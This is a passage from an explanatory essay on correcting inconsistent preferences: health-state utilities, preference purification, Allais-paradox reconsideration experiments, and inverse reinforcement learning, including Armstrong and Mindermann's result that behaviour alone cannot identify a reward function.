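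A healthy person who imagines having arthritis for a survey is probably in such a case, since her reference point comes from the interviewer's instructions. But a patient with chronic pain would lose the life she actually has if the operation killed her, so it is not obvious that she should value that life as if she were choosing between two futures without a reference point.

Whether the correction makes sense also depends on what the utility is for. The operation is almost the same gamble that the interviewer asked about, so the surgeon can already learn what the patient wants from her answer. Converting that answer into a utility, correcting it and then using it to overrule her is a roundabout way to advise a patient the surgeon can ask directly. The correction makes more sense when a health service is deciding, for example, whether to pay for physiotherapy that relieves pain without risk.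 The 0.90 reflects both how bad her pain is and how much she dreads gambling with her life, and only her pain is relevant to physiotherapy.

Bleichrodt and colleagues preferred interactive sessions to the formula. In these sessions, an interviewer shows people their inconsistent answers and asks them to reconsider. Whether people then accept the correction is a separate empirical question. They proposed the corrected utilities for when such sessions are impossible, such as when a doctor has to use an unconscious patient's old survey answers. The doctor then has to choose how to resolve any inconsistency, and using the uncorrected 0.90 is one such choice.

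### The inner rational agent

The correction belongs to a wider practice that the philosopher Daniel Hausman called *preference purification*. Economists who practise it treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes every person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a shell of faulty psychology. Economists describe the shell's faults in detail but offer no psychology of the agent inside.

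One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already had a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, so something has gone wrong if a person would give both answers. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high, $3.12 is too low, or the person had no settled value for a mug.

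A defender could reply that the true value is the one she would give if she reasoned perfectly. To test this idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning by choosing as Joe does.

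The patient could also have a SuperReasoner, a version of her who knows every statistic about the operation and calculates flawlessly but is just as afraid of dying in surgery. This SuperReasoner might decide that a 20 per cent risk was worth taking, that it wasn't, or that neither choice was better. The corrected utility of 0.65 implies the first answer, but only because the analyst has decided that her fear should count no more than expected utility allows.

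Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to find something like an inner rational agent in the brain's model-based system. Infante and colleagues discuss a similar idea, in which the agent is the slow, reflective part of the mind and the shell around it is the fast, automatic part. They object that the automatic part evolved first, so the reflective part probably developed to help it with difficult cases. There is no obvious reason why a part with that role should be able to make every decision by itself, let alone have a complete set of preferences.

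To say more about how rational preferences arise, Hausman defined a preference as a judgment that takes account of everything the person thinks relevant to how much she values the options. On this definition, Joe can't truly prefer cake just because it is at the front, since he would agree that its position doesn't affect its value. Infante and colleagues accept that such reasoning can rule out some sets of preferences, but Hausman denied that it must always produce a ranking. When the reasoning leaves two options unranked, a choice that depends on their position need not be a mistake that anyone can correct.

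Hausman (2016) replied in *On the Econ within*, dividing Infante and colleagues' case into three criticisms and questioning each. The criticisms are that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy their purified preferences. The division is useful because someone could accept one criticism and reject the others. For example, prospect theory might provide evidence about how the patient's fear affects her answers without showing that an adviser ought to ignore it. Infante and colleagues answered that Hausman's reply still relied implicitly on an inner rational agent.

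The debate has since moved towards what decision theory's requirements are for. Thoma (2023) notes in *Reply to Hausman* that Hausman now concedes that these requirements are idealisations. An idealisation can be good for describing how most people buy cars, but it is a weaker basis for telling the patient that her considered refusal is an error.

Infante and colleagues do accept some corrections. In some energy markets, companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and the price plans are so complicated that many customers pay more than they need to. It is fair to call this a mistake because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Electricity plans can be ranked by price without relying on the customer's judgment, but there is no similar way to rank chronic pain against a risk of death.

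### A correction that belongs to the planner

Sugden also offers a more sympathetic reading of Bleichrodt and colleagues. Citizens can reasonably expect a health service to justify its funding decisions consistently, but they have no such duty themselves and may consider each of their own choices separately. On this reading, expected utility is the right standard for the planner who runs the service, and the planner adjusts people's preferences to fit that standard. Sugden calls this *regularisation*.

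The planner first chooses a model that describes people's choices, such as prospect theory. Some of its parameters are worth keeping, including those that set the utility function, and the planner sets the rest to standard values. The standard value is 1 for both loss aversion and probability weighting, which reduces the model to expected utility. This wouldn't change the valuations of someone whose choices already obeyed expected utility. The planner doesn't claim that anyone else was mistaken, or that the resulting numbers are their true preferences.

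This avoids the inner rational agent, but the planner has several reasonable ways to regularise. One is to skip prospect theory and fit expected utility directly to people's choices, which for the patient's single answer gives 0.90 again. Planners who use prospect theory also have to choose a version of it. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, people also become less sensitive to gains and losses as these get larger. Bleichrodt and colleagues left this effect out of their utility function, partly to simplify the link with expected utility. Sugden considers this a good reason if the aim is a usable measure for public decisions, but a bad one if the aim is to discover what people truly want.

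After regularisation, the surgeon can honestly tell the patient that the health service counts her pain as 0.65 when it compares treatments, but not that 0.65 is how bad she really thinks it is. Using the number to press her to have the operation is paternalism, and Sugden asks only that officials who want to be paternalistic say so openly.

### Ranking options without a utility function

In 2007 and 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method that extracts no utility function, as Infante and colleagues describe. The planner first decides which features of a situation are irrelevant to a person's welfare, such as the position of food on a counter, and then looks at the person's choices across all variations in those features. The planner ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when both are available.

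Suppose one person would want at least 7.12 dollars to give up a mug but would pay no more than 3.12 to get one. The mug ranks above 2 dollars and below 10, because she has those preferences whether or not she already owns it. Neither the mug nor 5 dollars ranks above the other, because she would keep the mug if she had it but take the money if she didn't. The planner does not have to decide which of her valuations was the mistake, but cannot rank the mug against any amount between those two prices.

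With health, the gap can cover the decisions that need advice. Suppose that prospect theory, with the parameters used above, correctly predicts how the patient would choose from each reference point, and that the utility of her pain is 0.65. If her reference point is her pain, she accepts a cure with a risk of death of up to 10 per cent. If it is death, so that she sees everything else as a gain, she accepts up to about 15 per cent. If it is good health, which she sees herself as about to lose, she accepts up to about 33 per cent.

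A cure with a 5 per cent risk therefore ranks above her pain, and her pain ranks above a cure with a 40 per cent risk. Cures with a risk between 10 and 33 per cent are unranked against her pain, including the operation, which has a 20 per cent risk. Asking the question in more ways can't settle where they rank, since each new variation can only remove rankings.

Bernheim and Rangel let the planner recover some rankings by setting aside "suspect" choices, which a person makes when she can't pay attention, process information or carry out her decisions. The patient's ranking depends entirely on which choices the planner sets aside. Suppose the planner discards the answers she gave while imagining herself healthy, because she isn't healthy. The patient refuses the operation in every remaining case, so living with her pain ranks above the operation. The corrected utility gives the opposite advice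 because the correction removes probability weighting, which affects her choices from every reference point. A planner who believes that illness and the thought of death cloud her judgment, and so keeps only the answers she gave while imagining herself healthy, would rank the operation above living with her pain.

Bernheim tried in 2016 to define mistakes more precisely. He counts a choice as mistaken if the person bases it on a description of the options that conflicts with her information, and would choose differently without that misunderstanding. This works well for a patient who mishears "20 per cent" as "2 per cent". Sugden doubts that it works for probability weighting, because the planner would have to know how the person described the options to herself. A patient's refusal could come from a false belief about the risk or from a strong dislike of it, and computer scientists have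 proved for a more general case that observing behaviour is not enough to distinguish such explanations. The surgeon could find a misunderstanding by asking her to explain the risk in her own words, but would still have to decide whether to correct her fear of a risk she understands.

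## People shown that their choices break the rules of expected utility

A surgeon who thinks a patient's answers conflict can also show her the conflict and let her decide which answer to change, if any. Decision theorists have done this since the 1950s with people whose choices break the rules of expected utility. Each experiment extrapolates a real person's preferences by a small step. The researcher finds out what the person would prefer after more thought by asking them to think again, rather than by consulting a fitted function.

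### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais devised the best-known test in 1952. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the original amounts in French francs. A person first chooses between two gambles:

- A: 100 million for certain.
- B: 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

She then chooses between two more:

- C: 100 million with probability 0.11, and otherwise nothing.
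- D: 500 million with probability 0.10, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. If someone maximises expected utility and prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0)

Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0)

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0)

Subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

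0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100)

Her first choice implied the reverse, so no function u can satisfy both. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(500) = 1, her first choice requires u(100) to be more than 10/11, or about 0.91, and her second requires it to be less.

In the early experiments that Mongin reviews, between 27 and 61 per cent of people broke the rules of expected utility in choices like these. Choosing either A and D or B and C breaks the rules, but most of these people chose A and D. Random mistakes would not produce such an uneven split.

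A modeller could still reconcile these choices with expected utility by dividing the outcomes more finely, as with Maurice's holidays. Winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune is arguably a worse outcome than winning nothing in D.

### Savage's revision and Allais's refusal

During a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, Allais tried one or more problems of this kind on the American statistician Leonard Savage. Savage was there to defend expected utility, and his answers violated it. He returned to the problem in his book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide each gamble. With Allais's amounts, in millions of francs, the tickets pay:

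| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If the ticket drawn is numbered 12 to 100, A gives the same prize as B, and C gives the same prize as D. Only the first 11 tickets can matter, and on those A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Savage still wanted the certain prize, so he kept his first choice and reversed his second. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", a remark that Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) quote at the start of *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Savage granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be mistaken, but he thought that in a subtler sense they could be.

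Allais did not accept that the tickets could be considered separately. In A, the 11 tickets that win 100 million complete a certainty, whereas in C the other 89 tickets win nothing. A very prudent person might choose A, which pays 100 million, over B, which is worth 139 million on average, to be certain of a fortune. When neither gamble is safe, the same person might reasonably choose D, which is worth 50 million on average, over C, which is worth 11 million. Allais thought it could even be irrational for such a person to obey the independence condition.

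The argument was about what a rational person would do. By 1952 even some supporters of expected utility had given it up as a description of behaviour, and Paul Samuelson told the conference that it was rather insignificant for explaining how real people behave. Allais proposed to settle the argument partly by observing people whom everyone considered rational, which he called "the experimental definition of rationality". He sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to members of his seminar, and 46 per cent of those who answered the question about these gambles broke expected utility. Critics later mocked the idea that passing difficult exams makes someone a model of rationality.

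Mongin finds a better criterion in Allais's writings. On this reading, a rational person tries to fit her particular choices to general rules she is willing to answer for, and she does not change her mind when an opponent challenges her. Savage and Allais would then have been applying much the same test of whether a choice survives reflection. Savage's choice of D did not survive it, but Allais kept defending the pair Savage had given up.

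### Arguments from the experimenter

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, tried to find out what other people would do. According to Mongin, 38 business people made choices like Allais's and then read two answers, supposedly by other participants. One answer defended B and D by appealing to independence, and the other defended A and D by appealing to certainty. The business people wrote down which answer they preferred and why. MacCrimmon repeated this with small variations, then interviewed them to check that they had understood. In the interviews they moved towards independence, but Mongin doesn't say how far. The change is also hard to interpret, because MacCrimmon may have persuaded them when he meant only to explain.

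In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Each of their 29 participants first read an argument against the choices they had just made. Those who had obeyed expected utility read a case for Allais, and those who had broken it read a case for Savage. Afterwards, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would have. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck, few participants switched, though most would have if they had been deferring to what the experimenter gave them to read.

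Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order for 39 other people, who read and rated the arguments before choosing. This group tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices clearly followed expected utility. Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile the two experiments. Perhaps people who have already chosen A and D look for reasons to defend them, while people who have not yet chosen are still open to either pair. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

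Other experiments from the same decade were no more decisive. Herbert Moskowitz let people discuss the arguments with each other between two rounds of choices. They moved towards expected utility, but a significant proportion still chose as Allais would have. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to make many such choices and then rate general rules from 0 to 10. On average, they rated a rule of preferring certainty above the rules that express independence, and so did the ten people who had followed expected utility in all their Allais-type choices. A person's choices can therefore fit a utility function perfectly even if she doesn't accept the principle behind it.

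### Rules that people select for themselves

People risk nothing by rating a rule highly, so Nielsen and Rehbeck put money at stake. Their main experiment showed six rules, including transitivity and independence, to 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Diagrams showed the gambles as coloured circles, so participants had to judge each rule in general rather than for particular amounts. For each rule, a participant could either let the experimenters use it to make a later choice for her or make that choice herself. For instance, if she selected transitivity and then chose X over Y and Y over Z, the experimenters would choose X over Z for her. Any of these decisions might determine her pay.

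People might select rules to please the experimenter or save effort. To test for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity says that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer Z to X. On average, about 85 per cent of participants selected each rule and about 10 per cent selected its opposite.

The participants then made 33 choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Of the people who had selected independence, 75 per cent broke it at least once. Across all the rules, people who had selected a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not selected it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

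In the last stage, each participant saw the rule beside the choices that broke it. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, which tested only independence and its opposite. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way:

| Rule the person had selected and broken | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
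|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules (468 conflicts) | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| All six opposites (124) | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Independence, laboratory (96) | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory (29) | 24 | 28 | 38 | 10 |
| Independence, online (471) | 31 | 24 | 40 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online (216) | 31 | 22 | 41 | 6 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by the person's own standards, but they avoid claiming this about violations in general. The simpler rules also raise the 47 per cent figure considerably. People changed their choices in 79 per cent of conflicts with the rule that they should choose the same way each time they face the same pair. When their choices conflicted with independence, the rule that Savage and Allais disagreed about, people most often left the conflict unresolved.

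### Advice about retirement savings

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used the same general idea to measure how much risk people want to take. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. Some questions described the same decision in different ways, so anyone who followed the rules of expected utility would answer them the same way. When a student's answers differed, the researchers pointed out the inconsistency and let the student reconsider. They broke the rules down into steps small enough to seem self-evident, but never presented a rule as a general principle for the student to accept or reject.

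On average, the reconsidered choices fitted almost all of the rules better. The exception involved regret, which Benjamin and colleagues described in a 2021 version of their paper in terms of a "counterfactual reference point". Investors may care about how they would have done if things had gone differently, and pointing out the inconsistency did not bring these choices closer to the theory. Fitting a utility function to them might require treating regret as part of the outcome, which is also how the Allais choices can be made to fit the theory.

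The students also became less averse to risk, according to Benjamin (2022), a later summary with the same title that reports a sample of 601. Financial advisers usually ask only whether a client is more or less cautious than other people. Kimball (2020), in *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*, points out that economic theory requires a number for the client's attitude to risk. An adviser who took that number from the students' first answers would probably recommend safer investments than one who used their second answers.

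Benjamin reads the results as evidence that people usually break the rules by mistake. But this assumes, as he says, that the second answers are closer to what people really prefer. The experiment could not test this assumption, and because the choices were hypothetical, participants did not face the consequences of either answer.

### What a change of mind shows

Someone who changes her choices may have recognised a mistake, as Savage thought he had. She may also be deferring to the experimenter, or forming a settled preference for the first time. An adviser has good reason to act on the revised choices if she recognised a mistake, but much less if she was deferring.

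Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are the best available check on deference, since they came from the same experimenters in the same format as the genuine rules. If people simply obeyed whatever rule was on the screen, they would favour the opposites over their own choices as often as they favoured the genuine rules. But across all the rules, when people removed a conflict between a rule and their choices, they favoured the rule 79 per cent of the time if it was genuine and 36 per cent of the time if it was an opposite. The difference also held among people who had selected both a rule and its opposite, so it does not arise only because the opposites attracted more confused or obedient people.

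The check is much less reassuring for independence alone. Online, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite also in 31 per cent. The opposite of independence is an absurd rule, so people who changed their choices to fit it can't have done so because they recognised a genuine mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the similarity to noisier answers online, and people who selected the opposite of independence did tend to score worse on questions about the instructions. Even so, these results give little reason to think that people who changed their choices to fit independence had seen that Savage was right.

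The online participants also took a ten-question test of cognitive reflection, with problems that invite a quick but wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of conflicts and gave up the rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent and gave up the rule in 30 per cent. If careful thought revealed independence to be a requirement, we would expect more reflective people to side with it more often. People who gave up the rule took 41 seconds to make their first click, compared with 28 for those who changed their choices. The slower group may have been thinking harder, or they may have been confused or nearly indifferent.

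One participant's comment suggests that some of these preferences were new. The participant described the choices that broke the rule as "the ones that troubled me most to choose" and ended up switching all of them to what the rule recommended. Someone who finds two gambles hard to compare may welcome a rule for choosing between them. Using the rule is sensible, but it doesn't reveal a preference the person already had.

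Not every refusal to change is a considered rejection of the theory, either. Under dominance, one of the six rules, people should take a gamble if it gives them a better chance of beating any given amount of money. Ninety per cent of participants selected this rule, more than any other, and it is hard to imagine a good reason for breaking it. Yet people left 49 per cent of their conflicts with dominance unresolved. Many of them probably did not see how the rule applied, or did not want to spend more time on the question. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay a dollar to make a choice themselves, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last, which suggests they were getting tired.

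Better controls could help separate these explanations. Mongin recommends using new gambles in the final round. Someone who has recognised a mistake should avoid it there too, whereas someone who has merely given in on one question may repeat it. Experimenters could also invite people to reconsider choices that broke no rule, to see how often they change their minds for no particular reason. Nielsen and Rehbeck decided against this because they expected it to tire people further. An experimenter could test whether people make up their preferences as they go by giving everyone both arguments but varying the order of arguments and choices. If the final choices depended on the order, as they may have in Slovic and Tversky's experiment, it would be hard to say that either order had revealed what people preferred.

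### The same record with different revisions

Suppose two people both choose A and D, and on reflection both decide to obey independence. One follows Savage and changes D to C, which leaves them with the safer option in both choices. The other decides that 100 million for certain was less attractive than it first seemed and changes A to B, which leaves them with the riskier option in both.

A researcher could not have predicted this difference by fitting a utility function to their original choices. With u(0) = 0 and u(500) = 1 as before, a function that sets u(100) at 0.95 ranks A above B and C above D, and one that sets it at 0.85 ranks B above A and D above C. Each function matches only one of the two original choices, so those choices give no reason to prefer either function. Prospect theory can account for both A and D, but in doing so it predicts that people will keep choosing them.

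The researcher could try to measure u(100) more precisely by asking about other gambles. But different kinds of question often give different utilities, as they do for health states, so the researcher would first have to decide which kind to trust.

Some people will also refuse to follow independence at all, as Allais did. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, three pairs of choices tested independence, and a person could break it in two ways on each pair. The 96 conflicts therefore fall into at most six patterns, and each response accounted for fewer than half of them. Some people with the same pattern almost certainly responded differently from each other, as Ann and Ben did when they heard the same argument about foreign patients.

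A statistician might still predict some of these responses from other facts about a person, such as their score on the reflection test. But the statistician would first need to observe how other people respond when shown a conflict, and a utility function fitted to people's original choices does not contain that information.

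## Inferring a reward function from irrational behaviour

Savage explained in print which of his choices he had come to see as an error. A machine that learns by watching people usually has only a record of what they did, and its designers have to decide how to infer from that record what the people wanted.

### Learning what a teacher is trying to do

Programmers who train a machine by reinforcement learning give it a reward function, which is the field's name for a utility function over states and actions. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but a reward function for cleaning a table is much harder to write. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the machine watches someone clean tables and searches for a reward function that would explain what they did.

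A simpler method is imitation, in which the machine copies the person's policy (what they do in each situation). But a reward function is usually more compact than a policy, transfers better to new settings, and gives the machine a chance to do better than the person.

Suppose a driver gets to work in 20 minutes over a toll bridge that costs 3 euros, although a free road would take 30 minutes. On another trip she takes a free road for 25 minutes, although a tunnel that costs 5 euros would take 15. If she cares only about time and money, and would spend x extra minutes to save a euro, then

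20 + 3x < 30, so x < 3.3

25 < 15 + 5x, so x > 2

A single number x, between 2 and 3.3, summarises her attitude to tolls, while a copy of her behaviour would need an entry for every junction. If the bridge closes, the copy is no help, but the reward function still ranks the alternatives. A ferry that takes 25 minutes and costs 1 euro beats the free road for any x below 5. If there is a free 18-minute back-street route she has never discovered, a machine with a good map can find it and do better than she does by her own standards.

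Inverse reinforcement learning makes the clearest claim that an extracted function is more useful than the person it came from. A formula fitted to an expert's judgments improves on the expert by applying the same weights more consistently. Inverse reinforcement learning is more ambitious, because it keeps a person's goals and replaces the rest of their decision-making.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of. Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn a function with 360 million parameters that describes how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists use closely related methods to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that there was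 little past variation to learn from, so economists inferred car owners' preferences and calculated how they would respond to a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax.

### Treating mistakes as noise

These methods work only if people choose reasonably well. If the driver takes the bridge because she misremembers the toll, the limits on x are wrong. Most versions of inverse reinforcement learning allow for some error by assuming *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people take better actions more often:

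probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best action. If fruit has value 1, cake has value 0, and β is 2, she picks the fruit with probability e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88.

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume a person always picks the best option but sees things the observer cannot. One can therefore attribute the same unexplained variation either to mistakes or to good reasons that the observer has missed.

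The assumption that people are noisily rational fails when their errors are systematic, such as a habit of leaving the umbrella at home. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn about a person's reward function without assuming anything about her mistakes. They divide the person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which contains all her reasoning, biases included, and turns the reward function into a policy π:

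p(R) = π

They also assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up, so the only remaining task is to split π into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So an observer cannot rule out any reward function from the person's behaviour alone, however much of it they have seen.

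Suppose Nora eats fruit every morning and cake every evening, although both are always available. An assistant that will take over her meals is designed to serve whatever has the highest reward. What it should serve depends on which planner its designers think she has.

If Nora is rational, she takes the option with the higher reward. Fruit must then have a higher reward than cake in the morning and a lower one in the evening. We can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she eats and 0 to the alternative. The assistant will then serve what she already chooses, fruit in the morning and cake in the evening.

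Now suppose she follows her reward function in the morning, but temptation adds 2 to the value of cake in the evening. Her evening choice then shows only that

R(cake) + 2 > R(fruit)

If we also assume that her real tastes stay the same all day, her morning choice shows that R(fruit) > R(cake). So fruit is better at both times, by less than 2. We can set R(fruit) = 1 and R(cake) = 0, and the assistant will serve fruit both times.

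Finally, suppose Nora always chooses what she values *least*. Cake must then give her more reward than fruit in the morning and less in the evening. If we assign a reward of −1 to whatever she eats and 0 to the alternative, the assistant will serve cake for breakfast and fruit at night. The table lists two more planners that fit her choices equally well.

| How Nora chooses | Morning reward (fruit, cake) | Evening reward (fruit, cake) | What the assistant serves |
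|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with more reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Fruit, then cake |
| Gives in to cake in the evening | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Fruit, then fruit |
| Takes the option with less reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Cake, then fruit |
| Eats fruit in the morning to impress her family | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Cake, then cake |
| Eats the same whatever the rewards are | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |

All five explanations predict exactly what Nora does, and between them they support every possible menu. Watching her for another year would not help.

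Three of the rows are simple versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which exist for any policy:

- The indifferent planner produces π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is 0 everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the most immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. This reward function is the trivial utility function again.
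- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the least immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

Observing Nora in a more revealing situation would not settle the matter. If she began locking the cake away after breakfast, most of us would take this as strong evidence that she was trying to resist temptation. But the same behaviour also fits a greedy planner with a reward function that gives 1 to locking up cake. We find that explanation silly because we assume that hardly anyone values locked cupboards for their own sake, which is sensible but not something we learned from watching Nora.

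Being cautious doesn't guarantee the assistant low regret either. Its *regret* is the reward it could have obtained minus the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the assistant serves Nora one evening meal. The regret is largest, at 2, if the assistant serves something worth −1 when the alternative was worth 1. An assistant that always serves cake could have a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin to choose between the two foods gets an average reward of 0 whichever is the good one, so its expected regret is 1. Without further assumptions, no policy has a better worst case than the coin toss.

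### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not work for inferring a reward function from irrational behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

They argue that any planner and reward function that explain Nora's behaviour also contain her policy, because a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function recovers it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. A short program can also build each of the degenerate pairs from the policy. The greedy planner's reward function, for example, only has to return 1 for the action in the policy and 0 for any other. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

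The third step is that a sensible explanation is longer, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects each person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as Slovic and Tversky's participants did over the Allais choices. An explanation that classified one of the choices as an error would partly reflect its author's views.

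Armstrong said in a talk on the result that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to imply that people are fully rational and that every decision anyone has ever made was the best possible. An assistant that accepted this would never do anything for Nora that she was not already doing.

The third step is weaker than the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it mostly with informal arguments. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. For any explanation that fits, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones. The new explanation fits equally well and is almost exactly as long. So even if we found the right account of Nora by looking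 for simple explanations, we could not tell from simplicity whether to serve what she wants or the opposite.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the degenerate pairs score nearly as well as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but not mixtures that use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in others.

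Physicists also explain what they see by combining two unknowns, the laws of nature and the starting conditions, and simplicity seems to serve them well, so a critic might reply that the argument proves too much. But physicists can run a new experiment with starting conditions they choose and see whether the same law holds, whereas nobody can give Nora a different reward function and watch what her planner does with it.

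Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are premises about the reward function or the planner that observation can't supply. They regard their result as a case of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". (According to Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, merely assuming that a person has a utility function already moves that gap elsewhere without closing it.)

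### Unlimited data and the missing error model

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, gives a reason to expect that finding a suitable assumption will be hard, even though nobody seriously thinks that Nora eats what she values least. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we have to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thinks this problem remains wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

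A perfectly accurate model of Nora would only copy her, so the assistant needs an error model to do better than she does. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" and doubts that it would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. A machine also couldn't learn it in the usual way, by checking predictions against data, because that rewards only accuracy.

Christiano guesses that any principled scientific answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what most people want an assistant to pursue for them. He also thinks cognitive science may well conclude that the question is not well defined.

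Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be roughly right in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another. The method's success at Google Maps is therefore weak evidence that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Building in known biases

Psychology can supply an error model. Besides false beliefs, Evans and colleagues allow for hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

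Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 6. The doughnut shop is 10 steps away, the café is 2 steps further on, and the discount rate k is 1. When Alice sets out, the doughnut counts for 6/11 ≈ 0.55 and the café for 10/13 ≈ 0.77, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and the café for only 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she eats the doughnut.

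In the version that Evans and colleagues analyse, another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where Alice started, so she would have gone there if she had simply wanted a doughnut. Under their method, either her behaviour is very random or she failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut, but not so much more that she could have resisted. A second woman, Beth, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In another example, someone buys doughnuts on two trips out of three, yet the method gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A model that leaves out this bias implies that she prefers doughnuts.

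The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it allows for only a few kinds of planner. None of them seeks low rewards, so no data could lead the method to infer a planner that does. The 120 people who judged the walks of Alice and Beth also favoured temptation as the explanation, but they had seen earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Their agreement shows only that the method's interpretations of behaviour match people's.

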